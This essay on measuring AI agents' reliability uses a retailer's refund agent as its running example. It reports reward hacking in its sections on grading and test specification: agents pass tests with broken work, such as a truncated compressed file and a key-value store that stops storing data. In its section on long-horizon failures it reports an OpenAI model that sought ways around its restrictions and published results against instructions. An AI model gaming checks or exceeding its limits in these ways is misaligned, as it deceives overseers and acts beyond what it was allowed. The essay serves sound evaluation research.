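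Kantharuban and Mueller's own method, CUE, turns a past conversation into a numerical summary of how that person behaves and then into instructions for a model. It reproduced the agent's results better than other persona-based methods. In one of its two modes, the summary comes from a person's finished conversation about the task being simulated, and they acknowledge that they can't guarantee the summary contains no information about the outcome. The other mode, which generates new users, is more relevant to the retailer because it needs forecasts for customers who haven't written yet.

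### Patients asking for advice

The largest gap between simulated and real users comes from a medical study. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use at home. Each participant received up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. They had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

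The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the patient. They told it to act as someone without medical knowledge, to use lay language, to keep its messages short and not to invent symptoms.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
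| Real participants using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better at choosing a course of action than those without one, and were worse at naming a relevant condition. Developers couldn't have used the simulation to predict which scenarios would go badly. In scenarios where simulated patients did 10 percentage points better at choosing a course of action, real participants did only 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real results. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model.

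In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations with people, compared with 94.9% when they had the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those people supplied more later. People then had to choose among the models' suggestions, about a third of which were correct, and they often left out the correct one. That choice is probably easier for a simulated patient, because GPT-4o has the medical knowledge that the patient it plays is supposed to lack.

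A refund agent is exposed mainly to the first of these losses, because it decides on the refund itself and the customer doesn't have to pick the right answer from a list. She can still leave out that she bought the boots as a gift or has already thrown them away. The participants in this study were also acting out scenarios rather than actually ill, and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether the people using them will do better too.

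### Ranking agents with simulated users

Simulated customers can still be used to choose between agents if they raise every agent's success rate by the same amount, such as 14 points. As with sandboxes, the comparison fails if the simulation helps some agents more than others. Suppose one refund agent can find an order from a surname and postcode, while another needs the order number. The two will look equal if simulated customers always give the number.

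Neither tau-bench study can show how often this happens, because each had people talk to only one agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated their simulations with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the five simulators they tested kept roughly the same order on the index. But that check ranked simulators rather than agents, and it involved no new human conversations.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, come closest to answering whether simulated users rank agents as real people do. They compared nine agents that build things like web apps and games, with users who wanted the results for themselves. They ranked the agents by these users' reactions in about 1,000 sessions per agent, then had six simulators replay 351 other sessions. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of agents that two rankings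 put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

The simulator from *SimulatorArena* (2025), an earlier comparison of simulated and real users in maths tutoring and document writing, ranked the agents most accurately. Its τ was 0.67, meaning it ordered 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly. The simulator with the highest overall score, which was more faithful to real users' behaviour, had a τ of 0.44, or 26 correct pairs. Both figures may be too high, since the same model classified the reactions of the real and simulated users. In *KnowSim* (2026), simulated and human results for AI assistants also agreed only moderately, with rank correlations of at most 0.45 on maths questions and 0.49 on questions for experts. By the selection formula, a buyer who relies on results with a correlation in that range gets about half the possible gain from choosing.

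Simulated users can be too easily pleased, which is one reason for wrong rankings. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues describe a user who asked for a logo and banner for a video channel. One agent produced the image files, and another only wrote instructions for making them with a different tool. The simulated user called both results "perfect". Other simulated users did part of the agent's job by finding its programming errors and dictating the fixes, whereas the real users had only reported that something was broken.

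Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for the broad comparison, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that includes every kind of work and both easy and hard cases. If the ranking holds, the simulated results become much more credible. This is sensible, but a small human sample can confirm only large differences. If two refund agents each resolve about 80% of requests, the measured difference between them has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points after 100 human conversations with each. The retailer could use such a sample to discover that its simulated success rate is 14 points too high, or to rule out an agent that real customers can't work with. It would need more than a thousand conversations with each agent to distinguish two that are 3 points apart.

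## Whether a passing grade means usable work

Even if the retailer tests the agent with real customers and a perfect copy of the order system, it still has to decide whether the agent handled each request well. With 500 test cases, it will want to automate that decision, and the automated grader's mistakes will then affect the measured success rate.

A final-state check, like the one in tau-bench, compares the database after a run with the state that the designer expected. It gives the same verdict every time but doesn't cover most of what the agent told the customer. Unit tests similarly run parts of a program and compare the results with the right answers, so they check only what somebody thought to test. A model judge grades the agent's output, or the whole run, against written instructions. It can assess how clearly an agent explained a refusal, but it may accept an agent's false claim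 to have made a payment. An expert can notice a problem that nobody had listed, but costs far more and may disagree with other experts.

### Two kinds of mistake

Any of these graders can reject good work or accept bad work. Let p be the share of cases that the agent really handles well, a the share of good work that the grader accepts, and b the share of bad work that it accepts. The measured success rate is

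m = ap + b(1 − p).

Suppose the refund agent handles 60% of requests well, and the grader accepts 95% of good work and 30% of bad work. The measured pass rate is 0.95 × 60% + 0.30 × 40% = 57% + 12% = 69%, and about one in six of those passes is bad work.

The same grader would give an agent with a true rate of 20% a score of 43%, and an agent with a true rate of 90% a score of 88.5%. It therefore inflates the scores of weak agents most and makes agents look more alike than they are. An improvement in the true rate from 60% to 70% raises the score by only 6.5 points. The grader's two errors, passing bad work and failing good work, can also cancel out. If it accepted only 80% of good work, an agent with a true rate of 60% would score 60%, although one in five of its passes would be bad.

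A grader can rank two agents in the wrong order if one agent's failures are harder to spot. Suppose a second agent handles 65% of requests well, and its failures are so obvious that the grader accepts only 10% of them. It scores about 65%, lower than the first agent's 69%, even though the first agent handles fewer requests well.

### Patches that pass the tests

Software offers the best evidence on these errors, because researchers can run tests on a patch (a proposed change to a program's code) and then ask whether people would accept the same patch. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small comparison of this kind, in which an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Human developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each task and had written tests for it, which the agent couldn't see. The agent's patches passed all the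 tests 38% of the time.

METR's researchers then read one patch for each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge into the project's main code. Four had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its core function. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a patch that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers took to complete a whole task. Four patches are too few to estimate an acceptance rate. Even if half of all passing patches were acceptable, a sample of four would contain none about one time in 16.

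The reviewers in a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), were four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. They came from three of the 12 open-source Python projects that supply the 500 problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches from AI agents' attempts at the benchmark, most of which had passed its tests, and 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch.

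The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for disagreement among reviewers. After this adjustment, acceptance averaged about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 35 points before it, and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. If they recognised some of the human patches as already merged, the 68% is too high and the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

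Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, while others were only untidy. METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of passing. It gave them only one attempt, whereas a human developer can usually revise a patch after a review. The five models in the study date from mid-2024 to September 2025, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most recent, so the acceptance rates don't apply to current agents.

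Some newer benchmarks also grade patches by maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents one from the AI company Cognition that assesses whether a maintainer would merge the patch. According to *sudo L7* (2026), maintainers wrote its criteria, and a patch that misses any essential one scores zero. This rule can produce much lower scores than tests of function alone. For example, an agent that meets each of five unrelated requirements 90% of the time meets all five only 59% of the time.

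### Bad work that newer agents get past the tests

More recent agents also pass tests with work that doesn't meet the requirements. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,862 runs on five coding benchmarks by agents built on models such as GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had passed the tests in 4,487 runs. For each pass, a language model compared the patch with the task description and wrote a new test for each requirement the patch might break. A new test counted against the patch only if the patch failed it, the benchmark's reference solution passed it, and a second model agreed that the description called for the behaviour it tested.

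By this standard, 1,545 of the passes (34.4%) broke a requirement of the task, which lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. In one task, the agent had to produce compressed data, but the benchmark's test checked only that the result was smaller than another file. The agent passed by cutting the end off a valid file, which made the file impossible to decompress.

These figures give a rough estimate of b, the share of bad work that passed the tests. The agents failed the original tests in 4,375 runs. If all of those runs were bad, there were 5,920 bad runs in total and 26% of them passed, close to the 30% in the refund example. If some of the failed runs were good, b is higher than 26%.

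The estimate depends on language models reading the task descriptions correctly. Checking each new test against the reference solution removes many wrong expectations, but the reference can share a mistake with the new test. The method is still useful to a firm that runs many versions of an agent, because the firm can apply a test written for one faulty run to all later runs on the same task. On three of the benchmarks, auditing a sample of runs and sharing the new tests across runs found 72.4% of the faults at 15.4% of the cost.

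### Good work that the tests reject

Yao and colleagues checked only passes, so their method can lower a score but never raise it. OpenAI looked for the opposite error, correct work marked as failing, in SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

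In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a specific implementation. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One task was based on a patch that fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one.

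The audit concentrated on problems that a strong model often failed, so 59.4% is not the fault rate for the whole benchmark. About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were found to be faulty. METR's maintainers had found that the tests rejected a valid patch for only one of the 27 problems they checked, but METR had not chosen those problems at random. Faulty problems matter most when comparing the best agents. When OpenAI published the audit, the leading score was 80.9%, which left about 95 problems unsolved. Even if only some of the 82 faulty problems were among those 95, much of the remaining room for improvement depended on faulty tests.

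Faulty tests also give an advantage to a model that was trained on the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from a later release of the software. A model that was not trained on that release could write an equally good fix and fail the tests.

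OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with 731 public tasks. After auditing Pro as well, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and some task descriptions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour. Other tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

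The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can account for at most 70 points of that score, so at least 10 points came from broken tasks. OpenAI sells models tested on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in blaming the tests for failures. But it published specific faults in SWE-bench Verified that others can check, and weak tests make its models look better.

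### Reading the whole run

Customer-service benchmarks have similar faults, which a final score does not reveal. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined the complete logs of 13 agents on tau-bench's airline tasks. Each log contains the agent's instructions, messages and tool calls, the replies it received and the grader's decision. The researchers began with tasks that nearly every agent failed or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They had language models judge whether each run should have passed, without access to the official result, and then checked the findings by hand.

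Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the policy that the agent had to follow. In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and the other eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. The agents must therefore have completed fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks in all five attempts. The search for faulty tasks started from suspicious failures, so it was less likely to find tasks that were too easy to pass.

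Reading the logs can also reveal differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Both models are old, but the retailer could miss a similar difference between current models if it compared only their success rates. Real customers may also push harder than simulated ones.

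Two failures with the same grade can do very different amounts of harm. Kirgis and colleagues contrast a coding agent that fails because of a small typing error with one that deletes a branch of a project. They also cite customer-service agents that refunded or charged more than double the correct amount. The retailer's grader would give a $200 refund for $100 boots the same failing grade as a refund that was a day late.

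### Whether model judges agree with people

Reading 500 full logs by hand is slow, so most firms would have a language model read them. Kirgis and colleagues argue that this does more than move the grading problem elsewhere, because finding one kind of behaviour in a transcript is easier than completing a long task. They still recommend checking a balanced sample of the model's verdicts against human labels, on runs that nobody used to write its instructions.

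The retailer could use such a sample to correct its success rate. Suppose the judge passes 69% of runs, and staff regrade 100 passes and 100 failures chosen at random. They find that 83 of the passes and 10 of the failures were good work. The corrected rate is 0.69 × 0.83 + 0.31 × 0.10, or about 60%, with a standard error of about 3 points. The overall rate of agreement between the judge and staff would be less useful. If 95% of the agent's refunds were correct, a judge that passed everything would agree with staff 95% of the time and never catch a bad refund.

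OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro offers one comparison of models with experts. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision on whether it was broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, so the two groups disagreed on at least 49. Where the agents and researcher had named a fault, the engineers' view of what was wrong overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases.

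The two reviews differed most on weak tests, which let bad work pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-led review, so the agent-led review missed more of them. The comparison understates any difference between models and people because a person made the final decision in both reviews. It also can't reveal problems that both reviews missed outside the flagged tasks.

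Experts also accept work that doesn't do what it is supposed to. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 patches that coding agents wrote to make programs faster and that maintainers had merged. When the researchers measured the speed, 18 patches delivered the claimed improvement, three delivered less than claimed, and nine made no significant difference or made the program slower. A maintainer can tell whether a patch is tidy by reading it, but has to run it to find out whether it is faster. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests that came with a patch ran on the old code, they passed there too, so they couldn't have shown that the patch had changed anything.

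### When the test asks for the wrong thing

A grader can apply the requirements perfectly and still approve work that nobody wants. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe an example from their own work, in which a coding agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored data. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each one when the test requested it.

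Krentsel and colleagues trace the failure to two gaps. The requirement gap is the difference between what people want and what they write down. Nobody had written that the database must keep whatever values its users supply, and the researchers admit that it hadn't occurred to them. The model gap is the difference between the conditions a test assumes and real conditions. ("Model" here means a description of the environment, not an AI model.) The test assumed predictable values, but real users store arbitrary ones.

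Better tests don't make up for missing requirements. Random test values would have exposed this trick, but another version could have stored the values and lost them in a crash, unless the requirements also included surviving one. A mathematical proof would not have solved the problem either, because it can show that a program meets the written requirements under the assumed conditions, but not that the requirements or the conditions are the right ones.

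Yao and colleagues judged coding agents' patches only against the task description, so they measured how well the tests enforced the stated task. METR's maintainers also applied standards that the description left out, which revealed some of the requirement gap. Neither study put the patches into use, so neither could measure the model gap. Staff who regrade the refund agent's test runs couldn't measure it either. They might notice that a refund was unwise even though the policy allowed it, but not that the real payment system would have rejected it.

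Krentsel and colleagues doubt that anyone can close the requirement gap completely, partly because people discover what they want by seeing what they get. For example, a firm may not realise that it wants a person to approve large refunds until an agent has paid a four-figure one. That refund would comply with the policy and pass every test. A second AI agent that checks the first against the same incomplete policy is likely to miss the problem too.

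*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) therefore calls for people to address the requirement gap by approving what the tests will check, and for evidence from live use to address the model gap. Some of the model gap can be spotted before live use if the testers are unlike the eventual users. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of a medical device meant for patients, which trained nurses alone can't test adequately. The retailer would make the same mistake if its own refund specialists played the customers, since they already know which order number to quote and what the policy allows.

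## Rare failures and failures that build up over long runs

Even a perfect grader can only judge failures that happen during the test. If the refund agent completes 1,000 test cases without paying the wrong customer, the retailer knows that this mistake is uncommon, but not whether to expect it once a year or once a day.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the agent pays the wrong customer in a share p of cases, and that each test case is an independent draw from the requests it will later receive. The chance that n cases are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

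(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three.

After 1,000 test cases with no wrong payments, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 0.3%. An agent with a failure rate of 0.3% or more would pass all 1,000 cases at most 5% of the time. If the retailer handles 10,000 requests a month, the test result is therefore compatible with 30 wrong payments a month, although the true rate may be zero. The retailer would need 30,000 cases with no wrong payments to bring the bound down to one a month.

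Test cases are often less independent than the formula assumes. If the retailer made its 1,000 cases by rewording 50 old requests 20 times each, it has only about 50 trials for failures that depend on the kind of request, and the bound for those failures is about 6%. If it ran all the cases on one quiet afternoon, it has only one trial for failures that depend on the conditions that day, and no trials with an overloaded payment system.

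The bound also depends on the grader. If the grader detects only half of the wrong payments, the bound doubles. False alarms are a bigger problem when failures are rare. Suppose the agent fails once in 10,000 cases and the grader wrongly flags one good case in 1,000. Among 100,000 cases, staff would have to check about 110 flags to find 10 real failures.

Some failures are too rare to show up reliably in any sample a firm could collect. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it at least once (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000). A developer would need to replay about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

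An audit of about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new kind of misbehaviour, but it could rule out only kinds that occur in at least 0.00286% of conversations, or an average of 20 times in a sample of that size. This threshold assumes that the audit would catch any kind of failure that appeared at least 10 times. A failure with an expected count of 20 has only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times, so even if there were ten new kinds of failure this common, the chance of missing any of them would be at most 5%.

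The rule of three would give a much lower threshold, about 0.0004%, but only if the audit could recognise a new kind of failure from a single example. Given the limited evidence for the audit's sensitivity, it is already generous to assume that it never misses a new kind of failure with 10 examples. Even if that assumption holds, a failure just below the resulting threshold could occur 28 times a day in a service that sends a million replies daily.

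### Aircraft and driverless cars

Engineers ran into these limits long before AI agents, in software that controls aircraft and trains. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a tester can conclude when a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. They assumed that the program fails at a constant but unknown rate and that the tester begins with no idea what the rate is. The probability that the program runs for another t hours without failing is then

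t₀ / (t₀ + t).

An agent that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. Likewise, if the retailer's agent has handled 1,000 refund requests without a failure, it has an even chance of handling the next 1,000 without one, and about a 9% chance of getting through a month of 10,000 requests without one.

Civil aircraft are required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A tester with no other evidence would have to observe a billion hours without failure to conclude that the next billion have an even chance of being free of failure too. Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but most of the confidence then has to come from that knowledge. If the target is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, the tester essentially has to believe before starting that the system will meet the target.

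A good record with similar products justifies less of that confidence than people might expect. Under similar assumptions, if a development method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, the probability that it succeeds in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a supplier whose last five agents all worked well, that probability is 6/7, or about 86%. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because a new product is rarely drawn from the same set as the earlier ones.

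Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to observe very rare failures in testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours. Observing a single failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

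Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the same demonstration takes 1.3 years. The refund agent is closer to such a system than to an aircraft, because it can work through many test cases at once and the retailer can tolerate far more than one error in a billion. But Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, and this also applies to refunds if staff have to read each case.

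The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016). They estimated that driverless cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. This would have taken existing fleets tens or hundreds of years. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the report's simplest case, in which a car must drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the same distance, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles.

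Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles. It criticises RAND's statistical model as inaccurate when crashes are few and proposes another method. But any method needs more data to tell two low rates apart than to rule out a high one. The retailer needs only 300 cases with no wrongful refunds to rule out a rate above 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.8%, it would need about 35,000 cases for each agent.

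These calculations assume that neither the system nor its use changes. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini making this point while agreeing with RAND's conclusion. This assumption fits agents poorly, because their developers may replace the underlying model several times a year. After each replacement, the earlier failure-free cases are only indirect evidence about the new agent.

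### Estimating failures that the test did not produce

A tester can learn more from each case by measuring how close the agent came to failing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a bad reply once in a thousand tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a bad reply the request's elicitation probability. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the paper tries to predict how high these will be.

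Their method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample does. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For many kinds of data, the score of the riskiest request among n then follows a straight line:

score = A + B ln n.

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests expected in use.

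Suppose the retailer measures the probability p of a wrongful refund for each of 1,000 requests. The highest is 1%, and the tenth highest, which represents the worst of 100 requests, is 0.1%. So −ln p for the worst request falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, when the number of requests rises from 100 to 1,000. If this trend continues, −ln p falls by another third with every tenfold increase in requests. The worst request among 10,000 would then have a 4.6% chance of causing a wrongful refund, and the worst among 100,000 a 13% chance, although no request in the test exceeded 1%.

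In the main experiments, the researchers sent four Claude models requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the worst of up to 90,000. Forecasts from their extreme-value method were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but others were much further off, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of forecasts, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

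A second set of experiments was closer to ordinary business use. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked the model multiple-choice questions on topics such as avoiding shutdown. Their forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively, when no prompt in the test had pushed this probability past 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

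The method assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones, and that the ten riskiest test requests already lie on the straight part of the curve. The first assumption fails if customers discover a new trick after release. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in requests, so a forecast from 1,000 requests to a billion, a millionfold increase, would extend the line further than anyone has checked.

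It is expensive to measure a small probability by asking for thousands of replies to each request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost through weighted sampling, which statisticians call importance sampling. They steer a copy of the model so that it misbehaves often, collect its replies, and give each reply x the weight

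w(x) = probability of x from the original model / probability of x from the steered copy.

The average of the weights, counting harmless replies as zero, estimates how often the original model would misbehave.

Suppose the original model gives one particular bad reply once in 10,000 attempts, while the steered copy gives it half the time. Each bad reply has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 samples from the copy, about 250 are bad, and their weights add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. With 500 samples from the original model, the tester would have only about a 5% chance of seeing even one failure.

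Angell and colleagues tried this on five small open models and 313 harmful requests. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but with 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts at each.

Rewording a request often changed the risk more than asking again. The model Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of replying harmfully to one request, but 19% for the riskiest of 25 rewordings with much the same meaning. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to what customers will encounter. Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst risks among 70% of the reworded requests using estimates from the other 30%. But they split the rewordings at random, so most of the "unseen" requests closely resembled some in the first group, and entirely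 new requests would be harder to predict.

Testers need a model's weights (the numbers that define it) to steer it, so only the developer can run this test on most commercial models. The steered copy must also fail in the same ways as the original. If the original can send a refund to the wrong account but the copy almost never does, the estimate will usually leave out that failure. So far, Angell and colleagues have tested the method only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Over a long conversation, the statistical weights for each reply multiply together, so a few conversations could dominate the estimate and make it unstable.

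In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search in stages, without needing the model's weights. They start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme replies, generate similar prompts and repeat. If each of two stages keeps the most extreme tenth, and 30% of the final prompts produce the failure, its estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models such as GPT-5.4 write excessively long replies. However, the prompts they draw depend on another model's vocabulary, and the estimates changed substantially when they used a different model's vocabulary. They present the results as a way to compare models, not as estimates of how common a failure will be in use.

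Williams and colleagues suggest combining replay with weighted sampling: oversampling the conversations likely to cause trouble, then correcting for the oversampling. This would still miss failures that come from new abilities.

### Many steps in one run

An agent can also fail often on long tasks even when each step rarely goes wrong. If each step succeeds independently with probability s, all n steps succeed with probability sⁿ.

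| Steps in the run | 99% per step | 99.9% per step | 99.99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes a 100-step run without an error only 37% of the time. Tests on short tasks can therefore be very misleading about how the agent will do on long ones.

Agents complete more long runs when they can repair their own mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten mistakes before they do harm. Lasting mistakes then occur in 0.1% of steps, and about 90% of 100-step runs succeed. Some mistakes can't be repaired, though. If the refund agent opens the wrong order, it can close it, but if it pays the wrong customer, the retailer may never get the money back. Testing in a simulator that lets the agent cancel any payment would therefore overestimate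 how well it recovers.

The calculation also changes if errors cluster in certain cases. Suppose 90% of requests are easy and the agent never makes a mistake on them, but it gets one step in ten wrong on the other 10%. The average reliability per step is still 99%, but 90% of 100-step runs now succeed instead of 37%, because all the errors fall in the same tenth of runs. To forecast success on long runs, the retailer needs to know how errors are spread across cases as well as how common they are.

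Clustering makes retries and second opinions less useful. If errors were independent, retrying every failed run once would raise the success rate from 37% to 60%, but with clustered errors it would achieve almost nothing because the same hard requests would fail again. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in systems that run several separately written versions of a program and compare their answers. Even if the teams work independently, one version's failure on an input suggests that the input is hard, so the others are more likely to fail on it too. A second agent that catches 90% of mistakes on typical requests may catch far fewer of the refund agent's actual mistakes.

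Errors can also cluster in time. An average of 30 wrong payments a month could mean about one a day, or 360 in the one week each year when the order system returns outdated balances. The yearly total is the same, but the retailer would need very different arrangements for each.

An agent may also make errors more often as a run gets longer. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of error at each of its first 100 steps and a 1% chance at each of the next 100, and any error makes the run fail. A tester who ran only 100-step tasks would predict that 82% of 200-step runs succeed, but the true figure would be 33%. To detect this decline, the tester has to run tasks as long as the real ones. Showing that a failure occurs in fewer than 1% of ten-hour runs takes 300 runs without that failure, or 3,000 hours of agent time, and somebody has to check what happened in them.

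### Failures that appeared only in long use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures of this sort that existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI gave some staff monitored access to a general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company paused access after the model misbehaved.

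Persistence was part of the cause. When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user. The new model often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside its limits. If each attempt has a small chance of an unwanted result, a model that makes hundreds of attempts is much more likely to produce one than a model that stops after two.

In one internal exercise, OpenAI told the model to share its results only within the company. But the public instructions for the task called for publication, and the model published the results. OpenAI soon withdrew the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

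In other cases, individual steps looked acceptable but together led to a result nobody would have approved. This could happen with the refund agent if it is allowed both to send a replacement pair of boots and to refund the price. Either action is fine alone, but a customer who receives both gets the boots for free. A test that checks each action separately would pass this run.

OpenAI turned the failures it had observed into new tests. It had also found that models remembered their instructions less well as runs grew longer, so it trained the model to remember them better. It added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. It restored limited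 access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

OpenAI says that improvements on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in use. This link between a test and live results is encouraging, but the account includes no failure rates. OpenAI also changed the training, monitoring and user controls at about the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much the tests contributed. The replays could not reproduce each situation exactly, and they covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives only an even chance that several weeks without a failure will be followed by equally many more, and even that assumes that the model, safeguards and work stay the same.

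Tests based on incidents also bring smaller gains over time. The most common faults tend to appear first, so each new incident usually reveals a rarer fault than the last. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, although the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the retailer would have to rerun its old cases after every fix. The rule of three would again apply to a clean result.

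## How organisations change the result

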